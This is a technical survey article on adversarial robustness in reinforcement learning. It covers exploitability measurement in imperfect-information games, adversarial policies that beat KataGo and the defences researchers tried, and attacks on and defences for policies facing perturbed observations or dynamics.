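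MMD, PPO and PPG had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes matched or nearly matched them but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO in nearly every game. MMD was usually less exploitable than R-NaD, even though R-NaD has a proof that it converges to equilibrium. MMD ran with a constant $\alpha$, so even an exact tabular version would generally have stopped short of equilibrium.

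Too small an entropy bonus may explain why PPO did badly in earlier studies. Weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability, while the default in seven popular software libraries is 0.01 or less. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player with too small a bonus commits to one move and becomes easy to exploit.

The tuning may have favoured the policy gradient methods. Their starting value for the entropy bonus came from earlier MMD research that included two of these games, while most of NFSP's starting values came from an example for Leduc hold'em. The search changed most settings by no more than a factor of eight in either direction. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the other algorithms may lie outside that range, and they published every run so that others can check.

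They also say they haven't proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, and 10 million steps is a short run, since preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving. They tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), for instance, reports lower exploitability than earlier PSRO methods. Its tests include Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and a smaller form of Liar's Dice. In these games a policy can revisit the same few situations many times, which it can't do in the larger games.

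### How far the networks stayed from equilibrium

Exploitability in these games runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a best response wins every game from either seat. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code, they measured an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex after 10 million steps. If no games are drawn, an exploitability of 0.20 means the best response wins 60% of the time. These figures are nearly the same as those in the original MMD research.

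Table-based CFR came much closer to equilibrium after 512 rounds. The table compares it with table-based fictitious play and with PSRO networks across 50 combinations of settings:

| Game | Fictitious play, table | Best CFR variant, table | PSRO, best tenth of settings | PSRO, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | 0.72 or less | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.0006 | 0.75 or less | 1.00 |
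| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.102 | 0.0004 | 0.79 or less | 0.99 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.287 | 0.0004 | 0.80 or less | 0.99 |

The formula given for the software adds the two players' gains instead of averaging them, so the values in the two table-based columns may be double what they would be on the networks' scale. Either way, the best CFR variant was more than 100 times closer to equilibrium than the MMD networks. In the games other than Dark Hex, fictitious play was still far from equilibrium after 512 rounds, even though its steps were exact and its convergence theorem applied.

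The networks trained on much less information than the table-based methods, which cover the whole game in every round. Each network training step visits only one information set. Abrupt Dark Hex has 27.3 million information sets, so a network trained for 10 million steps can have visited at most 37% of them. Its policy for the rest relies on generalisation, which the convergence proofs don't cover.

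Dark Hex was easier because the first player has a winning strategy that needs no randomness. The second player loses against correct play, so only the first player's mistakes can count as exploitability. PSRO found an exact equilibrium in some Dark Hex runs, but the same settings failed with other random starts. Giving PSRO much longer to train each best response made the results worse in all four games in the table, probably because fewer best responses then fit into 10 million steps.

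### Trained attackers in larger games

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that three-by-three was the largest Abrupt Dark Hex board whose exact exploitability could be computed within the study's budget. In larger games, researchers instead freeze a policy and train an attacker against it.

*NashPG* (2025) presents another policy gradient method. It trains a new PPO attacker each time it evaluates a policy in a large game, and it also runs 1,024-game matches between its final policy and those of other methods.

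Holeček and Lisý used both exact and approximate measurement. Their method, NashDreamer, learns a model of the game's rules from real play, then trains the policy largely on imagined games. They prove that the result converges to a Nash equilibrium if the model is a perfect copy of the game's structure and R-NaD runs exactly. They add that the practical algorithm approximates each of these assumptions.

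In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, NashDreamer with R-NaD matched ordinary R-NaD's final score with about a quarter as many real interactions. In Leduc hold'em, the standard settings produced a more exploitable policy than training without a learned model. The model couldn't properly distinguish the possible deals, so the policy trained on a slightly different game. Even after retuning, the model sometimes dealt the same card to both players.

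For two larger games, they trained ten PPO attackers per seat and kept the best result. The games were Battleship on a five-by-five grid and Goofspiel, in which each player has 13 cards and secretly bids them for prizes. The table shows the attackers' total gain across the two seats at the end of training. Halving a figure makes it comparable to the averaged exploitabilities above.

| Training method | Goofspiel | Battleship |
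|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 1.155 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.168 | 1.169 |

R-NaD did better than MMD in Goofspiel, the reverse of their ranking in Rudolph and colleagues' games. In Battleship, MMD had lower average exploitability, but the gap was within the spread between training runs. Even the best Battleship policy lost an average of about 0.41 per game to its attackers, which means the attackers won roughly 70% of games. All these figures are lower bounds, and Holeček and Lisý warn against comparing them with exact scores or with results from a different attack budget.

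### What a match result can show

A match gives a lower bound on the loser's exploitability but no upper bound on the winner's. In Liar's Dice, for example, the selected MMD policy beat the selected PSRO policy by 0.49 per game, with the players alternating seats, so the PSRO policy's exploitability was at least 0.49.

The more exploitable policy can even win. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats the 40/30/30 policy, although its exploitability is ten times as high.

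Differences in exploitability can also fail to show up when trained networks play each other. In Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý found no visible difference in win rate between NashDreamer and the ordinary methods, even though attackers gained less than half as much against NashDreamer with R-NaD as against R-NaD alone. They therefore consider the attack results more reliable.

A fixed test opponent has the same drawback. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a brittle policy can do well on such tests by learning one opponent's flaws. *BluffJAX* (2026) compared NFSP versions of the algorithms PPO and PQN against an opponent trained by self-play. The PPO version had the higher average score in three of the six games, but the scores don't show which version would lose by more to a best response.

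### Superhuman play in Generals.io and Stratego

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players build armies and try to capture the opponent's base, seeing only the cells near their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for the game in seven days on four graphics processors. They used PPO with an entropy bonus, and the network played only against its current version, never against earlier ones.

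Their program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They deployed a running average of the network's weights, which consistently played better than the latest weights. Weight averaging can fail in general, but here the averaged networks came from one training run.

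These matches are weak evidence about the worst case. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the two top players averaged −0.48 and −0.28 per game against the program. If neither side has an advantage, those averages are lower bounds on the program's exploitability, but they add no information because exploitability can't be negative. On the ladder, the program faced many playing styles and opponents had two months to look for weaknesses, but none could train against a frozen copy for millions of games.

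In Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces, the strongest programs also use regularised policy gradients. Holeček and Lisý describe DeepNash, which uses R-NaD, as human-level, and a later program based on MMD as superhuman. So the method with the weaker theorem again produced the stronger player, though the programs differ in other ways. Rudolph and colleagues list only approximate exploitability or head-to-head results as evidence for R-NaD in Stratego, not exact exploitability. The theorem's guarantee of a policy that no opponent beats on average is therefore untested at that scale.

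## Can weak opponents beat superhuman policies?

Go programs stronger than any human have lost most of their games against opponents that amateurs can beat. Researchers trained these opponents, called adversarial policies, against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. KataGo's developer and the researchers then tried several defences, but new adversarial policies beat all of them.

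### Robots that win by falling over

The method began with *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), which describes attacks on policies that had learned by self-play to control simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests. In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave's team froze the runner's policy and used PPO to train a new blocker against it, for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's training had taken.

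The new blocker flailed on the ground and never stood up or touched the runner, but the runner usually failed to cross the line. To find out why, the team gave the victims a false reading that always showed the opponent in a typical starting position. These "masked" victims did worse against normal opponents but much better against the adversarial policies. The adversaries were therefore winning by changing what the victims observed, which they could do only by moving their own bodies.

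As a defence, the team trained the victim for another 20 million steps, with half the episodes against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. The victim learned to withstand that adversary and lost little of its ordinary skill. But repeating the attack produced a different adversary that tripped the victim up.

These robots were worse at their tasks than humans, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Testing KataGo could show whether much stronger policies have weaknesses too.

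### Training an attacker against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. KataGo trains by playing itself, and its network learns to predict the moves the search rates highest.

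Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, adapted this procedure to train an attacker:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate the victim.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary search would assume that the opponent plays like the searcher.
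3. Once the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or to one that searches more.

The attacker needs to run KataGo's network on positions of its choice but doesn't need to see the network's weights. It models KataGo as playing without search, because simulating the search as well would multiply the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes.

The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It left a few stones in an area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if those stones no longer mattered, but under the scoring rules it was trained to use, they stopped the area from counting toward its score. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the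 adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

### The cyclic attack

Training a new adversary against the patched version produced a more serious attack. The adversary builds a small group of stones, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and the adversary captures the whole ring at once. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

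The cyclic adversary won all 1,000 of its games against the unpatched KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour for each move on high-end consumer hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

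A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, the expert won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Skill against one opponent therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

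KataGo was already known to be exploitable in theory, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. The attack established a large lower bound on its exploitability. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, equilibrium play averages 0. A 97.3% win rate therefore means that KataGo's exploitability at that search setting is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. The attack also showed that finding such a large weakness took less compute than training KataGo.

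The attack sometimes works on programs that the adversary never trained against. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players using the cyclic plan have beaten both, along with two more programs, FineArt and Sai. Keeping a program's network private is therefore only a partial defence.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training the adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 network playing at 4,096 visits.

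In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks from this training and two other defences. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing mistakes that a human wouldn't make, takes a lot of compute to attack, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

The first defence was to train KataGo on known positions. By 2023, games using these positions made up a few tenths of a percent of its self-play, and the defended program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, raising its win rate from 0% to 92% using 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

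Another newly discovered weakness, the "gift attack", doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but Go's rule against repeating a board position forbids the move. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input even marks the moves that the rule forbids.

The second defence, iterated adversarial training, alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the improved defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones.

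The final defender still lost to new attacks. An adversary trained without access to the intermediate defenders won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the final defender's computing power. The last adversary in the sequence used 26% of the final defender's computing power and won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer program reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

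The table gives adversary win rates at different amounts of search. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the nonprofit FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
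| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the sequence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds also show how a weak adversary can make a policy look safe. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly against their defenders, but the last adversary beat every defender in the sequence. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training, which means the adversary gap was large in those rounds.

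### What the defences gained

Defending against a fixed attack took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. An attacker who can't keep adapting to the program would therefore struggle to beat it.

The defences also made attacks harder when the program searched more. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. The May 2024 network lost less often at 65,536 visits than the undefended KataGo did at 10 million, about 150 times as many.

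With little search, the defended program was no harder to attack. At 256 visits, the new adversary learned to win more than 60% of games after about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor, less than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo.

None of the defended programs avoided mistakes as reliably as a human. The new cyclic attacks differ mainly in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against. A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

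Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, and more varied ones, which would require more efficient ways to find them. They also suggest training against many different opponents with methods such as PSRO, although PSRO produced some of the most exploitable networks in Rudolph and colleagues' small games. Another option is to keep updating the program while an attacker is learning to beat it, so that the attacker can't practise against a fixed copy.

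### Why does the weakness persist?

One explanation is that self-play rarely produces ring-shaped groups. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the network relies on patterns that work for ordinary groups. For example, a group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent can't fill. Such a point usually doesn't count if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This rule of thumb can fail when the group loops back on itself, and the network has trained on too few loops to learn the exception.

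The defences partly support this explanation, because adding examples fixed most of the known positions. But the defender that went through nine rounds had trained on many cyclic games and still lost to new versions of the attack. Wu points out that the ring's size, the number of empty points around it and other nearby groups can combine in an enormous number of ways. People usually understand the idea after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of many separate variations.

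Wu had also suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local method for judging groups that doesn't extend to large rings. The vision transformer result shows that convolution can't be the whole cause, but architecture may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers handles circular groups better. Tseng and colleagues say this network was more robust on a set of known cyclic positions but still made mistakes. KataGo's defended networks also did well against known attacks before new adversaries beat them.

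A commenter on *Beyond the Board* proposed that the attacks delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the program's search to reach. Consistent with this idea, more search does help. But the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search corrects the error only if it looks far enough ahead to find the capture. The losses at 10 million visits show how much search this can require.

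These explanations are compatible. Most likely, self-play gives the network too little experience with rings, so the network misjudges them, and a search of practical size doesn't look far enough ahead to correct the mistake. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play in particular, because an opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to steer the game towards them. They didn't test this by training a Go program differently.

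Self-play in Go carries no worst-case guarantee after any finite amount of training, because the convergence proofs assume exact steps and unlimited training. By mid-2026, KataGo's public training run had produced about 95 million games, but Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so KataGo has to generalise to almost all of them.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has improved since Tseng and colleagues attacked it, so their win rates may not apply to its newer networks. Its training site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that a later transformer-based network analyses games significantly better at about the same speed and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. In the interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it once misjudged. He still considers the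 problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. According to 华侨网's news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin began the deciding game with a two-stone handicap and an estimated 99% chance of winning. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The report describes a quiet game in which Shin avoided fights and secured territory, so it wasn't an adversarial attack. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, an expert using the cyclic attack could beat an older KataGo even after giving it nine stones.

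Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the Go program AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that the strongest programs are now beatable. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his advice to play as if you were stupid, which he said can work even after giving the program nine stones. He also claimed that this would have beaten AlphaGo. His remarks are weaker evidence than recorded games, but they match what Wang and colleagues found.

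### Attacks that change the rules

All of these adversaries followed the rules of the game, so an exact minimax policy would have withstood them. Their success shows how far the trained policies were from exact minimax play. Even with perfect training, the minimax guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can change the rules.

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker who removes some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. The attacker must always leave at least one action, and the victim isn't told that any are missing. A real system could similarly lose options if a motor failed or a software service shut down.

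In the Kuhn poker example, the damage depends on which action the attacker removes. The second player's best response won an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. All of this came from calling a bet with a king, because the results of the other five situations cancel out. If an attacker removes the option to call there, the player must fold the king and loses an average of 1/12 of a chip per hand, which lowers the player's average result by 0.25 of a chip. Removing a random action in a randomly chosen situation would reduce it by only about 0.06 on average.

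Kujur trained attackers to find such actions in larger games. In a version of Leduc hold'em with 40 cards, a neural network victim lost 0.09 per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 when actions disappeared at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which to remove. Some of the difference between the last two losses may come from how many situations each method changed. In ordinary Leduc, where both methods changed exactly the same number of situations, the victim lost 2.32 per hand to the trained attacker and 1.03 under random removal.

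In the main tests, the attacker could see the victim's private card. When the attacker saw only the public card and the betting, the victim still lost 1.71 per hand in ordinary Leduc, compared with 0.98 under random removal. The effect also appeared outside poker, in a chase on a five-by-five grid. Always removing "up" didn't hurt the player being chased, because it found another route. An attacker that chose which move to remove at each position lowered the player's average reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

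In a Leduc game with ten cards, further training with the same actions missing didn't restore the victim's results. The victim may still have learned well, because removing actions creates a new game that may have a lower value for the victim, and no policy can guarantee more than that value. A result of −3.00 therefore doesn't measure exploitability, since part of the loss may be unavoidable. A guarantee would have to include the missing actions in its uncertainty set from the start.

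### When the adversary sabotages itself

Adversarial training works naturally in zero-sum games, where an opponent who makes the victim lose is also playing to win. In a cooperative game, the players share a reward, so an adversary told to minimise the victim's reward can simply ruin the task for both. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. A small game illustrates the problem. The victim chooses a row, its partner chooses a column, and both receive the number shown:

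| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner trained to hurt the victim always chooses E. The victim then receives −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing about working with other partners. The adversary that minimised return in the maze experiments caused a similar problem by making most of the cheese unreachable.

The proposed remedy requires the adversary to be rational, meaning its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the victim could play. This rules out E, which is never the best choice, but allows C and D. If the victim always plays A, the adversary can still choose D, the best response to B. The victim can improve by playing B more often. At equilibrium, it plays A and B equally often and averages 0.5 with any rational adversary.

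Training a neural network to satisfy this requirement directly is difficult. Rational policy gradient instead gives the adversary a training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to maximize its reward with the manipulator. The manipulator predicts how the adversary's policy will change over its next few training steps and adjusts its play so that the adversary will do badly with the real victim. In the example, a manipulator that plays B trains the adversary to play D, which exposes a victim that always plays A. The manipulator is needed only during training.

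Lauffer and colleagues report that their method avoids self-sabotage and trains more robust policies than earlier methods in several cooperative games. In zero-sum games such as Go, the rationality requirement changes nothing, because hurting the victim is already the adversary's best response. The method therefore doesn't fix KataGo's vulnerability to weak opponents.

The requirement also shrinks the uncertainty set. In the example, the guarantee of 0.5 covers partners who choose C, D or a mixture, but the victim receives −1 if a partner chooses E. A robot trained this way might work well with unfamiliar but sensible people and still have no protection against someone who wants the task to fail. Training also enforces the requirement only approximately, because the manipulator looks just a few steps ahead and estimates the effects from sampled games.

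## Do policies trained against disturbances withstand stronger attackers?

Policies trained against disturbances usually withstand attacks better than ordinary ones, but their scores often drop when researchers build a better attacker. On a simulated four-legged robot, one robustly trained policy averaged 2,511 points against the strongest attack known at the time and −1,296 against a stronger one developed later. The theorems behind this kind of training don't rule this out, because they either assume an exact solution or give bounds that are too loose.

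### Changed dynamics

When nature is the adversary and chooses the transition probabilities $P$ from an uncertainty set, the model is called a robust Markov decision process. The robust Bellman equation defines the best worst-case return from each state $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The agent picks an action $a$, and an adversary then picks the worst transition probabilities allowed for that state and action. Robust value iteration starts from a guess for $V$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. The method converges to the optimal worst-case policy if a table can hold the values and the uncertainty set is known.

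The robust Bellman equation assumes that nature chooses separately for each state and action. This keeps the calculation manageable, because each minimum can be computed separately, but it also allows combinations that could never occur. Suppose a robot must cross two patches of ground in a steady wind. A north wind gives it a 10% chance of falling on the first patch and 30% on the second, while a south wind swaps these probabilities. In either wind, the robot gets across with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The equation allows the wind to change between patches, so it uses the worse wind for each and gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

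The 0.49 is a valid lower bound, but planning for it can make a policy too cautious. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small grid with one goal and several cells that end the episode with a penalty. With a fairly large uncertainty set, robust value iteration avoids the path to the goal.

Deep versions approximate almost every part of the equation, starting with a neural network in place of the table of values. A simulator only produces samples from the dynamics it is running, so training can't compute the minimum over the whole uncertainty set. Some methods instead train an opponent to disturb the agent, and others search for the worst values of a few physical parameters, such as mass or friction. Fixing those parameters for the whole episode rules out impossible combinations but makes the worst case harder to find.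 Both approaches leave an adversary gap, because the worst case they find may be milder than the true one.

### Perturbed observations

An attacker can also falsify what the agent observes without changing the world itself. For example, a car with a slightly wrong GPS position may drive into a wall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the agent a state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, but the next state and the reward depend on the true state. Usually $B(s)$ lets the adversary change each number in the observation by at most $\varepsilon$.

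As in games, finding the strongest adversary against a fixed policy is a single-player problem. Finding the best policy is harder, and there may be no policy that is best in every state. Suppose an episode lasts one step and starts either in state A, where only "left" earns a reward of 1, or in state B, where only "right" does. The adversary can make either state look like the other. A policy that trusts its observation earns nothing, because the adversary always swaps the two. Always going left earns 1 in A and 0 in B, always going right does the reverse, and choosing at random earns 0.5 on average in both. No policy is best in both states, and no deterministic policy matches the random one in both. A designer can still maximise the worst-case return averaged over starting states.

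In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) exclude perturbations that change which action is best. They prove that an optimal robust policy then exists and is also the best policy without an adversary. They also argue that the excluded cases are very rare in complex tasks. In their analysis, ordinary training still produces fragile policies because it minimises an average error, while robustness requires a small maximum error.

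### Four ways to train for false observations

Zhang and colleagues' method, SA-Reg, penalises a policy for changing its action probabilities when the observation changes slightly. For each state in the training data, it searches for the permitted perturbation that changes those probabilities most, then adds the size of that change to the training loss.

RADIAL trains on pessimistic action probabilities. It first calculates how far any permitted perturbation could move each action's probability. The training loss then uses the lowest possible probability for actions that are better than average and the highest for those that are worse. If perturbations could move a good action's probability anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, the loss uses 0.5.

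A small change in action can still be disastrous next to a cliff. WocaR-RL, which Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced, therefore estimates the long-term return under attack. It trains an extra network to satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that a permitted perturbation could trick the policy into choosing. Training then favours actions with high values of $Q$. The method also includes an SA-style penalty, with more weight on states where a wrong action would cost more.

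In practice, WocaR-RL computes a set somewhat larger than $A_{\text{adv}}$, so an exact solution would give a lower bound on the worst-case return. But WocaR-RL trains a network to estimate that solution, and with continuous actions it searches for the minimum by gradient descent. Both steps can make the estimate too high.

ATLA, the fourth method, alternates between training the agent and training an attacker against it. Liang and colleagues note that this requires extra experience from the environment. They also found that an agent trained with PA-ATLA, a later version, learned to hop on one leg, and they suggest this may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker.

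### From SA-Reg's theorem to its code

Let $D(s)$ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in state $s$ and those in any state the adversary could show instead. This distance is the most that the probability of any set of actions can change. Zhang and colleagues bounded the largest loss from any starting state by

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \, \max_s D(s)$$

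where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. Their program, however, adds up the penalty over states from sampled episodes. It can't check the maximum over all states, so the theorem did not cover what the program minimised.

Andam and colleagues found a missing factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term of the original constant. They corrected it and proved a bound that uses an average:

$$J(\pi) - \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}[D(s)]$$

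The average is over the states that the policy visits without an attacker, with earlier steps counting for more. The same bound follows from a short argument:

1. Run the policy with true observations and again with false ones, using the same random draws where possible. While both runs choose the same actions, they pass through the same states.
2. In state $s$, the runs can be matched so that they choose different actions with probability at most $D(s)$.
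3. After a first difference at step $t$, the remaining discounted rewards can differ by at most $2R_{\max}\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$.
4. Adding this up over all steps brings in the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the average of $D(s)$.

The bound doesn't need separate terms for states that only the attacked policy reaches, because step 3 already assumes the worst outcome after the first changed action. That assumption makes the bound valid but very loose.

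With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction only raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attacker can cause a loss of more than 200. The bound equals 200 when the average of $D(s)$ is 0.01, so it is informative only when the average is smaller. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 20, the average would have to be at most 0.001.

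For a policy that draws a single continuous action from a normal distribution, a distance of 0.01 means that the attack shifts the mean by about 2.5% of a standard deviation. The experiments also tested deterministic policies, for which the distance is 1 wherever a perturbation changes the action even slightly. With continuous actions, this could easily happen in nearly every state, which would make the bound 20,000.

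The program departs from the theorem in other ways. The training states come from the previous policy, which adds a term equal to twice the constant times the average distance between the old and new policies. If that distance is 0.01, the term is 400, twice the largest possible loss. Training omits this term and relies on PPO to keep each update small. One version of SA-Reg searches for the worst perturbation with noisy gradients and can miss it. Another calculates an upper bound on the change a perturbation can cause.

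The penalty could overwhelm the reward if it were weighted by the theorem's constant, so earlier methods generally use a smaller, tuned weight. Andam and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 for SA-Reg. They also developed RaC ("robustness as a constraint"), which raises the weight when a bound exceeds a tolerance and lowers it otherwise. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial are meant to limit the loss under attack to a chosen share of the normal return, and RaC-Mono is meant to keep the worst-case return from falling between updates. These methods estimate the constants from recent episodes and rescale the gradients, so they don't enforce the theorem exactly either.

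### Better attackers, lower scores

The first attacks used gradients to choose each perturbation separately. MaxDiff changes the policy's action as much as possible at each step. Robust Sarsa first trains a network to estimate how good each action is, then steers the policy towards actions the network rates poorly.

Later attacks plan ahead, so they can use perturbations that have little immediate effect but steer the victim into a state where it will perform badly. SA-RL trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to choose the perturbations directly. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, in which a trained "director" chooses how the victim's action should change and a gradient calculation finds a perturbation that has this effect. When observations are large, the director has fewer numbers to choose than SA-RL's attacker, but PA-AD requires access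 to the victim's network.

The table gives average returns on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that observes 111 numbers. In every test, the attacker could change each number by at most 0.15.

| Training | No attack | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-Reg | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA, with SA-Reg | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
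| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

If MaxDiff had been the only test, SA-Reg would have seemed to make the robot almost immune to attack. PA-ATLA, which trains against PA-AD, held up best against PA-AD. It also did about as well against SA-RL as ATLA, which had trained against SA-RL.

PA-AD isn't always stronger than SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, SA-RL reduced ordinary PPO's return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD. But on the video game Pong, SA-RL barely affected an agent that normally won by 21 points, while PA-AD made it lose by 21 with the same limit on perturbations. Both attacks would find the strongest adversary if their training problems were solved exactly, but the attackers are also trained networks, so they fall short of what their theorems guarantee.

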